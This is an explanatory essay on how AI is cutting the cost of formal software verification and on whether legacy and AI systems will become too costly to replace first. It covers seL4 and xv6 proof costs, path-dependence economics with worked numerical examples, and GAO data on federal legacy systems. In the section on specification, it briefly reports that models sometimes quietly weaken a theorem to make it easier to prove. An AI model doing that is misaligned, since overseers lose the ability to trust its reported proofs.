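# Will affordable software verification arrive before unverified AI systems and legacy code become too costly to replace?

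## What verification guarantees, what it has cost, and why timing matters

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, rather than testing, to establish that software does what it should. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do, and then constructs a proof that the program meets it for every input the specification covers. A small program called a proof checker examines each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Researchers have built verification tools since the 1960s and have used them on an operating-system kernel, a C compiler and some cryptographic software. Most other software, including most of what hospitals, banks, power grids and armed forces depend on, has no such proof.

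AI is now making proofs much cheaper. Meanwhile, organisations still run legacy software, which is old and costly to change or replace, and they are installing AI systems whose behaviour nobody has verified. If these systems become too costly to replace before proofs become affordable, the proofs may come too late to help. How serious that risk is depends partly on which guarantee organisations want, because some cost far less than others.

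### The ladder of assurance

Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It affected a function that lets a client check whether its connection to a server is still alive. The client sends a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the server sends that many bytes back. A client that sends "hello" and the number 5 receives "hello". In essence, the programmer forgot to compare the number with the message's real length, so a client that sent "hello" and the number 500 would receive "hello" followed by 495 bytes of whatever lay next in the server's memory, possibly passwords. Reviewers missed the bug for two years, and the clean-up cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Leonardo de Moura in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*.

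Testing means running the function on chosen inputs and comparing its replies with the expected ones. It rules out errors on those inputs only, so the tester must assume that untried inputs behave the same way. Twenty tests with correct lengths would all pass. Fuzzing, in which a machine generates very large numbers of odd inputs, is much more likely to try a false length, but it still covers only a sample of the possible inputs.

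Memory safety is the guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. Languages such as Rust enforce it with checks during compilation and while the program runs. In a memory-safe version of the function, a request for 500 bytes of a five-byte message ends in an error, and the neighbouring memory stays private. The server may still crash whenever somebody sends a false length, and the function could still return "olleh" instead of "hello". If the programmer reuses one large buffer for every client, the extra 495 bytes may also expose the previous client's message, because they lie inside memory the function is allowed to read. The guarantee also assumes a correct compiler and correct code in the passages marked "unsafe", where Rust permits operations that the compiler cannot check. Those passages account for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem,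 according to a 2026 talk from the organisation that develops the Lean proof assistant.

A proof of one property guarantees more, but only about that property. One could prove, for example, that every byte of a reply is a byte the same client has just sent. That proof would cover all messages and all numbers, and it would also rule out the leak through the reused buffer. It would not rule out a function that never replies, since an empty reply contains no stolen bytes.

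Full functional correctness closes that gap because the specification defines the right behaviour in every case. The server must return the message if the number matches, send no reply otherwise, and keep running. A proof rules out every departure from the specification, but it doesn't cover anything the specification omits. De Moura gives the example of encryption code whose running time varies slightly with the secret key, so an eavesdropper could learn the key by timing the code. A proof rules this out only if the specification covers timing.

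Both kinds of proof also depend on a trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. It always includes the proof checker and the processor, and often the compiler. The specification may also be wrong. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, accept the cynic's remark that a proved program has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They answer that their specification was a third the size of the code and used simpler concepts, which made it easier to reason about, and that whole classes of bugs disappeared.

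### The price in 2009

The seL4 project became the standard measure of how much work it takes to prove software correct. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Designing and writing its 8,700 lines of C took about 2.2 person-years. Proving its functional correctness took about 20 person-years, 9 of which went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the proof ran to 200,000 lines. The proof still didn't cover the whole kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified and excludes the boot code and the assembly code. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are also much longer than the code, at eight times the length of the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification*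 (2025).

The money paid for a proof that exposed 144 defects testing had missed. Before verification began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had found 16 defects in the C code. Many of the defects the proof exposed were simple typing errors or misreadings, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Keeping the proof up to date added to the cost. Adding one feature, a single-use permission for replying to messages, changed less than 5% of the code but invalidated many facts the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took the team about a person-year. Few owners of software that changes every month could have paid for that much work.

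Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, works the seL4 figures out at 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of labour for every line of code. He also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs. His explanation of why industry stayed away is economic: for most systems, the expected cost of bugs was lower than the expected cost of proving them absent. In symbols, let *C* be the cost of the proof, *B* the expected loss from the bugs it would remove, and *s* the share of that loss that falls on the developer. A developer has a financial reason to pay for the proof when

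*C* < *sB*.

Kleppmann notes that users, not developers, bear the losses from bugs, so *s*, the developer's share of the loss, is small. But he thinks the cost of verification, *C*, was so high that most developers would have chosen not to verify their software even if they had borne the whole loss.

He expects AI to lower *C* and raise *B*. Language models can write proofs, which lowers *C*, and a false step does no harm because the checker rejects it and the model tries again. *B* rises because AI also produces a great deal of code that people would otherwise have to review by hand.

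De Moura puts more weight on *B*. He argues that AI generates code faster than anyone can check it, and that engineers stop understanding their own systems. An attacker can also study a fixed set of tests and plant a bug that passes all of them, which is not possible against a proof that covers every input. He cites an AI-written proof about zlib, a common compression library, as a sign that costs are already falling. He has a stake in the outcome because he created Lean and, according to Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), is a vice-president at Amazon's cloud division and chief architect of the Lean organisation.

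Neither argument addresses *s*. A supplier whose customers absorb the losses will keep underinvesting in proof until proof costs very little, or until laws or buyers shift some of the loss back to the supplier. Kleppmann himself suspects that the limiting factor will soon be culture instead of technology.

### The price in late 2026

The best recent measurement comes from MIT. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, using AI agents to write the proofs. xv6 is close in size to seL4, so the two can be roughly compared.

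| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines, about a fifth of them generated by tools |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | 102 days, two researchers with AI agents |
| What the proof describes | C source code, one processor core | Compiled program, several cores |
| Bugs found by the proof | 144 in the C code | 11 in the kernel |

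The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, excluding rented machines and the two researchers' time. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, devised the overall method and helped design the intermediate specifications. Even if both had worked on nothing else for all 102 days, their total effort would be a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4.

The two proofs also guarantee different things. The xv6 proof covers the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. But it does not show that every process keeps making progress, or that one process cannot leak data to another. The seL4 team did prove that every call to their kernel finishes. Some of the saving may also come from seventeen years of improvements in tools, and a typical team would not have the two researchers' long experience with verified systems.

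Maintaining a proof also takes less work than it used to, and the drop may be larger than for writing the first proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof to a new version of the kernel's source 26 times. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and the longest took 12.2 hours. These were mostly small changes, so they can't be fairly compared with the person-year the seL4 team spent on a deep one, but most changes to working software are small.

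AI companies have meanwhile pursued breadth. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the verification firm Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had proved key security properties of the reference code for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole Signal library. Both projects proved chosen properties, which puts them on the third rung of the ladder, not the fourth.

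The Signal work also shows human labour shifting from proof to specification. Nobody needs to read its 6.5 million lines of proof, because a machine checks them, but people do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specification and processor description on which the proof depends. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, writing for a company that sells verification, argue that specification and modelling have become the bottleneck. Delegating that work to AI is risky because a proof checker will accept a theorem that is weaker than intended. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), whose author used a model to complete in four days a compiler proof comparable to one that had taken months by hand, warns that models sometimes quietly weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove.

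### The timing argument

Kleppmann's comparison concerns the cost of producing a proof. An organisation that wants to replace an old program with a verified one also faces the cost, *R*, of converting data, retraining staff, adapting connected systems and risking an outage on the day of the change. Replacement pays only when *C* + *R* < *sB*, where *s* is now the share of the loss that falls on the organisation.

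1. The cost of proof, *C*, is falling and will keep falling.
2. The cost of replacement, *R*, grows while a system stays in use, because more data, habits and other systems come to depend on it.
3. A proof protects people only if somebody runs the program that the proof describes.
4. Organisations replace a working system only when they expect to gain by it.
5. So there may be a period after which a cheap proof no longer gets used. Once *R* alone exceeds *sB*, even a free proof does not justify the change.

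The evidence for the first premise is good, though it comes mainly from experts working on small programs. Britain's research agency ARIA is also backing it with public money. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out plans for tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce verified artefacts quickly and at scale. The second premise is much less secure.

Engineers can sometimes verify an existing program without replacing it, which reduces *R* to the cost of installing patches. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved theorems about a kernel whose designers had not planned for verification, and they changed little in it beyond fixing bugs. The argument is therefore strongest for old programs that nobody understands well enough to specify, and for AI models, since nobody can yet write down precisely what counts as a good answer from a chatbot.

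People who accept this picture still disagree about how hard replacement will become. If AI can translate old code and move old data cheaply, *R* may fall alongside *C*, and affordable verification would not arrive too late. If *R* consists mostly of retraining, contracts and new safety approvals, cheaper code will do little to reduce it.

They also disagree about whether partial guarantees are enough. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends, as a lower-risk bet, verifying widely used codebases under 200,000 lines, with concrete plans for getting the verified versions adopted. This strategy works well if most serious attacks must pass through a few chokepoints (components that an attack or fault has to get through before it can do great harm), but badly if attackers can go around them.

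The remaining dispute is whether heuristic fixes, which are repairs without a proof, make proofs unnecessary. Anthropic argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. Galois, another company that sells verification, looks forward in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* to security that does not depend on racing to patch the next flaw. Verification found 144 defects in seL4, while people using and porting the kernel found 16. This gives that view some support, but those people were working in 2009, without AI bug-finders. Patching needs no specification, and it already works on programs far too large to verify. If AI finds and repairs nearly all the bugs that matter, *B* becomes small, and even a cheap proof may not be worth buying.

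## Path dependence and switching costs: when a better technology fails to replace an older one

The timing argument assumes that a system becomes harder to replace the longer people use it. Economists have studied this idea since the 1980s as path dependence, meaning that the product a market settles on depends partly on the order of past events, not only on which product is best. They disagree about how often path dependence keeps a worse technology in use. If it often does, organisations may stay with unverified software that everyone would gain by replacing; otherwise, old software probably survives because the benefits of replacing it don't justify the cost.

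### How an early lead becomes permanent

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose immediately. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each technology also has increasing returns, meaning that it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience and improve it.

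Let *x* be the number of buyers who have already chosen A, and *y* the number who have chosen B. Let *p* and *q* be the amounts that each earlier adoption adds to a new buyer's payoff.

| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally prefers A (*a*₁ > *b*₁) | *a*₁ + *px* | *b*₁ + *py* |
| Naturally prefers B (*b*₂ > *a*₂) | *a*₂ + *qx* | *b*₂ + *qy* |

A buyer who prefers A will still choose B if B's lead is large enough, that is, once

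*y* − *x* > (*a*₁ − *b*₁)/*p*.

Suppose such a buyer starts with a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. Once B leads by more than 20 buyers, even people who prefer A choose B, so everyone chooses B from then on and its lead can only grow. Until one technology gets that far ahead, the lead drifts up and down like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. Sooner or later it crosses one of the two thresholds, but nobody can tell in advance which one.

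The winner may also be the worse technology. In one of Arthur's numerical examples, the first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster with adoption and would be the better choice once more than about thirty people had adopted it. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the next buyer, and no one adopts B. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the published version of the model, adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily undo the result.

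Arthur simplified the model by assuming that buyers cannot wait, that later adoptions do not affect them, and that nobody owns or prices either technology. His critics attacked all three assumptions.

### The keyboard

The theory's most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter in the late 1860s and early 1870s to stop the metal typebars from jamming, and Remington put the machine into production. At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival machines that could not jam soon appeared, some with more sensible layouts. Yet by the mid-1890s, as jamming was ceasing to be a problem, the industry was settling on QWERTY.

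David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which developed in the late 1880s on Remington's layout. A typewriter became more valuable to an employer if trained typists could use it, and typists' skills became more valuable if many employers owned machines with the layout they knew. Each new typist trained on QWERTY therefore made it more useful to everyone else. Typists also could not easily unlearn the layout.

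In David's account of QWERTY, the cost of converting typists was rising while the cost of converting machines was falling, so manufacturers changed their machines to suit the typists. Cheaper engineering made it easier for rival manufacturers to adopt QWERTY, though it could have freed the market from it. If proof becomes cheap while staff habits and data formats remain expensive to change, we should likewise expect engineers to fit proofs to the interfaces people already use.

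Whether QWERTY is actually worse is much less certain. David repeats a claim from US Navy experiments in the 1940s that retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days. According to a sympathetic review of their book in Mises Daily, David's main critics, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, object that Dvorak held the patent and conducted the Navy's 1944 test himself. *Separating Myth from Probability* (Kay, 2011) found strong support for David's arguments, but it covers the layout's origins and evolution, so it does not settle how much typists would gain by switching.

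Experiments have not supported the theory either. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 study in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets and found none. They concluded that the danger lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets. This suggests that lock-in does not happen easily, though a laboratory can hardly reproduce decades of accumulated training and data.

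### Who goes first

Switching costs and network effects can both keep a user on an older technology. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, explain that switching costs arise because a buyer wants today's purchase to work with earlier ones, while network effects arise because a buyer wants to be compatible with other people. For example, a bank that must convert twenty years of records to change systems faces a switching cost, whatever other banks do. If other banks must be able to read its payment messages, it also faces a network effect. The bank can decide to pay the switching cost on its own, but it can escape the network effect only if others switch too.

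Network effects can keep users on an old standard even when they would all be better off moving to a new one, a problem called "excess inertia". *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) shows that this can happen when users must move gradually, because the early movers suffer disproportionately from temporary incompatibility. Farrell and Klemperer describe two versions of the problem. In one, users stay put because each expects the others to. In the other, all of them want to move, but the first to do so takes the greatest risk.

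New users may also move to a new standard too quickly and strand everyone who still depends on the old one, which Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum". Inertia therefore isn't proof of waste, because staying compatible has real value, but it can be very strong. Farrell and Klemperer cite a rule of thumb from Andy Grove, then head of the chipmaker Intel, that an incompatible improvement must be "ten times better" to succeed. They also note that coordination may become harder as the installed base grows, so a new technology may have only a narrow window to displace the old one. This is the closest the theory comes to supporting the timing argument's second premise, but Farrell and Klemperer offer it as a possibility and do not estimate how fast the difficulty grows.

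An organisation can often adopt verified software without waiting for others to switch. A bank can run a verified encryption library while every other bank runs an unverified one, as long as both produce the same messages. Moving to a new operating system, programming language or data format is harder because other people's programs and skills have to change as well. Farrell and Klemperer list several things that reduce inertia, including converters between old and new systems, running both at once, and a large user whose move brings others along. A defence ministry or a big cloud company could be that user.

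An older technology can also persist because knowledge of the new one spreads slowly. American railways went on buying new steam locomotives long after diesel ones came into use. Sunk costs cannot explain this, since the railways were paying for new machines either way. Jovanovic and MacDonald (1993), in *Competitive Diffusion*, argue that the purchases are consistent with information about diesel spreading slowly. An organisation that buys unverified software in 2026 may likewise be free to choose verified software but not know how to specify it, use it or judge a supplier's claims.

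### The sceptics' reply

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists had used the term "path dependence" for three different situations. They illustrate all three with the contest between the videotape formats VHS and Beta, which VHS won.

- **First-degree path dependence** is persistence without any loss. If the formats were equally good, the market's choice was arbitrary and lasting, but harmless.
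- **Second-degree path dependence** is regret that nobody could have avoided. If Beta turned out to be better for reasons no one could have known at the time, buyers still chose sensibly.
- **Third-degree path dependence** is an avoidable error. Buyers had, or could have obtained, the information to choose better, and some feasible arrangement would have let them act on it, but they didn't.

They count only the avoidable error as a market failure, and they think it is rare. They argue that VHS deserved to win the real contest because its larger cassette held more tape, so it could always offer a better combination of picture quality and recording time.

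Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar case against Arthur's numerical example. If buyers know that B will be better once enough people adopt it, and expect that to happen, they will choose B from the start. If nobody knows, choosing A is bad luck, not an error. An avoidable error therefore requires somebody who knows that B is better but fails to profit from knowing it. An owner of B could pay the first buyers to adopt it and recover the money from later ones. They calculate that with 100 expected adopters, a monopoly owner of A could profitably spend up to 1,450 on these payments and an owner of B up to 2,090, so the owner of B should outbid the owner of A.

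Predictions of lock-in have also failed in software. The European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its rivals, but Spulber (2008) points out in *Unlocking Technology* that the prediction was badly wrong.

The bidding argument is weaker where nobody owns the better product. Farrell and Klemperer observe that sellers of an open product cannot recover the money they lose by charging early users less than cost. Many of the programs most worth verifying are open source, including the libraries in Anthropic's project with Theorem. Whoever pays to verify one of these programs cannot charge the later users who benefit. A cloud company that runs a library on millions of its own machines may still pay to verify it, but it will choose the libraries that matter to its own business.

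Liebowitz and Margolis's definition of an avoidable error also has a problem, because it treats the cost of organising a collective switch like any other cost. If millions of users would gain by switching together, but organising the switch would cost more than they would gain, staying put counts as efficient. The definition almost guarantees that avoidable errors will be hard to find. *Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) gives a more practical test, drawing on the economist Oliver Williamson: anyone who alleges a market failure should name a specific policy whose benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of administering it.

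### Which degree unverified software fits

Most legacy software fits the second degree of path dependence, in which the regret is unavoidable. When proofs cost as much as seL4's did, it was reasonable for organisations to buy unverified systems, and few people could have foreseen that AI would make proofs cheap. Keeping the old program can still be sensible today. Liebowitz and Margolis note that a firm will keep using an inferior machine it already owns as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one.

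New purchases are harder to excuse, because it is now public knowledge that proving software correct has become cheaper. A buyer can still prepare for this at little cost by insisting on documented interfaces, exportable data and a written description of what the system must never do. If a buyer skips those precautions and later cannot afford to replace the system, the error was avoidable and counts as third-degree path dependence.

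That reasoning doesn't apply to every property of an AI model. A hospital that installs an unverified chatbot has no verified one to choose instead, because nobody can yet specify what a good answer is. The hospital can still avoid some regret by making sure it can change the model later, although contracts and working routines may make that expensive.

### A worked example of the replacement period

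The timing argument compared the cost of proof, *C*, and the cost of replacement, *R*, with the organisation's share of the avoided losses, *sB*. A simple illustration shows how the three interact. The figures are invented and the units arbitrary. Let *t* be the number of years from now, and suppose that

*C*(*t*) = 100*e*^(−0.5*t*) and *R*(*t*) = 10*e*^(0.2*t*).

The cost of proof then falls by about 39% a year, while the cost of replacement rises by about 22%.

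| Year | Cost of proof | Cost of replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 14.9 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 22.3 | 35.8 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 49.5 | 51.4 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 73.9 | 74.6 |

If the benefit is worth 50, replacement pays only from about year 2.1 to year 7.8. Before that, proof is too expensive, and afterwards the organisation depends too heavily on its old system. If the benefit is worth 30, replacement never pays, because the total cost is lowest in year 4.6, at about 35. If the cost of replacement stays at 10 instead of growing, an organisation with a benefit of 50 can replace its system profitably at any time after about year 1.8.

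Making proof cheaper barely delays the end of the period. If the cost of proof fell twice as fast, the period would begin at about year 1.0 instead of 2.1. But it would end at year 8.0 instead of 7.8, because by then nearly all of the cost is replacement. Halving the cost of replacement throughout would keep the period open about three and a half years longer. On these assumptions, an AI tool that converts data and adapts connected systems would help a latecomer more than a better theorem prover would.

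The weakest assumption is that the cost of replacement grows while the benefit stays fixed. A system often becomes harder to replace because more people rely on it, which also means its failures do more damage. If the benefit also grew by 22% a year, the period would never close. It closes only if replacement costs grow faster than the harm that verification would prevent. That could happen when a system gathers undocumented connections without gaining users, but the economic theory gives no reason to expect it everywhere.

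### Why falling prices cause delay

An organisation may also put off a replacement that would already pay. Suppose that running the verified system brings a benefit *b* every year, that the discount rate (the yearly return the organisation could earn on its money elsewhere) is *r*, and that the cost of verification, *C*, falls at rate *g*. Leave the cost of replacement aside for the moment. By waiting a little longer, the organisation gives up benefits at a rate of *b* a year. In return it saves *rC* a year in interest and *gC* a year from the falling price. It should therefore wait until

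*b* = (*r* + *g*)*C*(*t*).

Suppose verification brings a benefit of *b* = 10 a year for ever, the interest rate is *r* = 0.05, and the cost of verification starts at 100 and falls at a continuous rate of *g* = 0.5 a year. The benefit is worth 200 today, so buying now would leave the organisation 100 better off. But waiting gives up only 10 a year in benefits and at first saves 55 a year through interest and the falling cost. The best time to buy is about 3.4 years from now, when the cost has fallen to about 18. Waiting until then leaves the organisation about 153 better off in today's money. If the cost stayed at 100, waiting would save only 5 a year in interest, and the organisation should buy now.

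News that proof is getting cheaper can therefore lead even sensible buyers to delay using it. Including the growing cost of replacement from the earlier example moves the best time to adopt proof from 3.4 years to about 2.9, so an organisation that tracks the price of proof but ignores its own growing dependence on its existing system will wait too long.

If everybody waits for verification to get cheaper, the price may stop falling. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Arthur's numerical example contains "a payoff to waiting". Each technology improves as more people adopt it, so everybody would prefer to go last. Verification used to work partly this way. Later projects could reuse tools the seL4 team had built, so somebody had to go first before the price could fall. AI weakens this problem because companies improve their models for many other reasons, which makes proof cheaper even if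 few people are buying it.

Waiting also has value when the future is uncertain, because it lets a buyer learn more before choosing. Farrell and Klemperer argue that markets tend to undervalue this, so societies may commit to a technology too early. But postponing verification keeps the choice open only if the organisation doesn't become more committed to its current system in the meantime. A hospital that puts off the decision for three years while connecting more equipment to its current system makes that system harder to replace, even though it hasn't decided to keep it.

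### Harm to people outside the sale

So far the buyer has counted only its own losses. If attackers break into a hospital's records system, patients lose their privacy, and other hospitals may have to take in emergency cases. Economists call such harm to third parties an externality. The buyer's share of the loss, *s*, excludes it.

In the worked example, if replacement would prevent losses of 50 and the organisation would bear 60% of them, its own benefit is 30. It therefore never replaces the system, although society would gain if it did so between years 2.1 and 7.8. If its share were 80%, it would replace the system, but only between about year 3.1 and year 6.4. Below about 70%, there is no period in which it would do so. Externalities also lengthen the delay caused by falling prices. If the organisation receives only 6 of the 10 units of yearly benefit, it does best to buy after 4.4 years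 instead of 3.4.

Buyers would spend too little on preventing harm to others even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right that markets almost never get stuck with an inferior product, so this argument doesn't depend on QWERTY, network effects or any failure to coordinate. Liebowitz and Margolis's demand for a specific and affordable remedy still applies, whether the remedy is liability, a subsidy or a government deadline.

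The subsidy needed to make replacement worthwhile also depends on when it is offered. The organisation with a 60% share would need 80 today, slightly more than 5 around year 4.6, and about 45 in year 10. In year 10, replacement would cost 74.6 and prevent losses of only 50, so society would do better to keep the old system.

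## How long old software stays in critical infrastructure

The worked example assumed that an organisation could replace a system in the year it decided to. Large public bodies take far longer, and some start several replacements before one succeeds. The record for US federal agencies is unusually detailed because government auditors publish the ages of the agencies' oldest systems and the dates by which the agencies hope to replace them.

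### Federal systems up to 60 years old

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for the US Congress. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies which old systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the 69 systems they named on 16 attributes, such as age, security risk and running costs, and selected the 11 with the worst scores. Those 11 cost about $754 million a year to run. The table shows seven of them.

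| What the system does | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware | Planned completion of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 years | 2 years | No plan |
| Processes taxes (one of two) | 59 years | 1 year | Milestones incomplete |
| Supports clinical work and patient administration | 55 years | 1 year | End of fiscal year 2035 |
| Processes taxes (two of two) | 51 years | 6 months | Milestones incomplete |
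| Supports radiation monitoring | 51 years | 16 years | December 2028 |
| Manages aeronautical information | 31 years | 16 years | 2030 |
| Helps operate certain dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years | August 2027 |

Four of these systems are more than 50 years old but run on hardware no more than two years old. The agencies that own them have kept the old programs and kept buying computers that suit them, much as typewriter makers adopted QWERTY to suit typists. Owners can therefore replace worn-out hardware without reconsidering the program that runs on it.

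GAO published a similar list of ten systems in 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished replacing three of them. Of the other seven, six had expected completion dates, the latest in 2035, and one had none. Agencies can postpone these dates, unlike the deadline for year 2000 repairs.

The 2019 list also allows a rough test of the timing argument's second premise, that systems get harder to replace as they age. Four of the ten systems were more than 40 years old in 2019, including a 45-year-old system at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. By 2025, agencies had not finished replacing any of these four, but they had replaced two of the four systems that were less than 20 years old. This fits the premise, but ten systems are too few to separate the effect of age from those of size and importance. Agencies did better on the longer list from which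 GAO drew the ten, completing 28 of 65 modernisations.

### Why replacements run late

One cause is lost knowledge. Both tax systems use COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and assembly code, which is specific to one type of processor. GAO warns that fewer and fewer people have these skills and that agencies may have to pay extra for them. The shortage also makes the old programs harder to replace or verify, because someone must work out what a program does before writing its successor or a specification to check it against.

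Poor planning can also waste years. The Department of Veterans Affairs has tried four times since 2001 to modernise its health records system. It abandoned the first three attempts because of concerns about planning, high costs and slow delivery. The fourth began in 2017 and reached its first hospital in 2020. Five medical centres had received the system by April 2023, when the department paused the rollout because veterans and clinicians reported that it did not meet expectations. In March 2025 GAO found that users at those sites were still generally dissatisfied.

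Air traffic control has similar problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered 105 of its 138 systems unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, and 58 of those had critical effects on the safety and efficiency of US airspace. Once the FAA has planned a replacement, the project takes more than 12 years on average to complete. GAO blames this partly on a failure to divide projects into manageable pieces.

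The federal student aid office fell behind on replacing two old systems, and officials blamed staff shortages and heavy workloads. According to GAO, keeping one of those systems longer than planned would cost at least $26.5 million.

Even where *C* + *R* is less than *sB*, so that replacing an old system would be worth the cost, an agency may be unable to find the money in this year's budget. Federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on computing and security, and about 80% of it goes to running what they already have, so it is not available for replacement. Not all of that 80% is spent on legacy software, and GAO cannot say how much is.

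Congress created a fund in 2017 to help agencies replace old systems. Agencies expected 24 of its projects to save about $756 million in total, but by December 2023 those projects had saved only $14.8 million. Many projects were unfinished, so more savings may come later, but an agency cannot count on quick savings to pay for the next replacement.

GAO's 11 systems do not include bank ledgers, bedside medical devices or weapons, so their ages don't show how old the software in those sectors is. Banks that still run COBOL face the same shortage of programmers. Makers of medical devices and weapons often have to repeat tests and safety reviews after changing approved software. Factory and power plant operators may have to stop equipment before updating its controller. A machine-checked proof could shorten a safety review if the regulator accepted it as evidence, but it would not remove any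 need to stop equipment for the update.

These timescales matter for verification because owners rarely replace a whole system. At the FAA's average pace, a replacement planned by the end of 2026 would be complete around the end of 2038. An agency that chooses a design just before proof becomes affordable may keep the resulting system for another 30 or 40 years. The replacements due between 2027 and 2035 are therefore unusually good opportunities to require documented interfaces.

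### Fixing, installing and replacing

When somebody finds a flaw in a system, the supplier usually writes a patch and the owner installs it instead of replacing the system. Three delays therefore affect how long a system stays vulnerable, and AI does not shorten them equally.

| Delay | Recent measurement |
|---|---|
| Writing a fix | Median of 36 to 45 days for outside reports to Google's Chrome browser in 2026 |
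| Installing the fix | Median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to have used |
| Replacing the system | More than 12 years on average for planned FAA projects |

AI has so far made little difference to the time suppliers take to write fixes. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, examined data from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to suppliers and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time to a fix was longest in the most recent period, at 148 days, but that period covers only 28 cases over six weeks. Chrome's developers have become somewhat faster, with the median falling from 50 days in 2020–2023 to 36–45 days in 2026. They fixed flaws in 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. Those reports may have been clearer, or the flaws simpler or more urgent, so the difference does not prove that AI speeds up repair.

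These medians also leave out unfixed flaws, which matters when AI produces reports faster than people can deal with them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts 217 public fixes from a project that had reported thousands of flaws.

Installing patches adds months. The credit-rating company Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's published these figures in October 2026 using data from February, which covered flaws disclosed over the previous two years. It cautions that patching times may have changed since.

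Other measurements are lower. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* gives an earlier Moody's figure of about 59 days for flaws used in ransomware attacks, which organisations presumably treat as more urgent. Channel Insider's *Dataminr* (2026) reports that the median rose from 32 to 43 days, citing data from the telecoms company Verizon and the security firm CrowdStrike. The estimates cover different flaws and organisations, but all exceed a month.

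Attackers move much faster. Data from the security company Rapid7 show that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If attackers begin using a flaw after seven days and its owner patches it after 87, the system is exposed for 80 days, even if a model wrote the patch instantly.

A proof can protect users within months if engineers verify a library and keep its interface, because owners can receive the verified version as an ordinary update. If the proof covers a new system, owners may wait more than a decade for that protection.

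Some systems cannot receive updates. Seven of the 11 systems GAO reviewed have known security flaws that their owners cannot remove without modernising the system. One agency protects its old components by disconnecting them from its network and the internet. This reduces the danger but works only for systems that can operate without a connection.

### Android and the case for leaving old code alone

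Rewriting all old software would be extremely expensive. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Dan Wallach, a programme manager at the US military research agency DARPA, cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines of code, or $1,000 a line. Google's experience with Android, its operating system for phones, suggests that most of this spending may be unnecessary.

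Around 2019 the Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code. It kept most of its existing C and C++ and only fixed bugs in it. Google (2024) explains that this could work because people gradually find and fix the flaws in unchanged code, which leaves most vulnerabilities in new or recently changed code.

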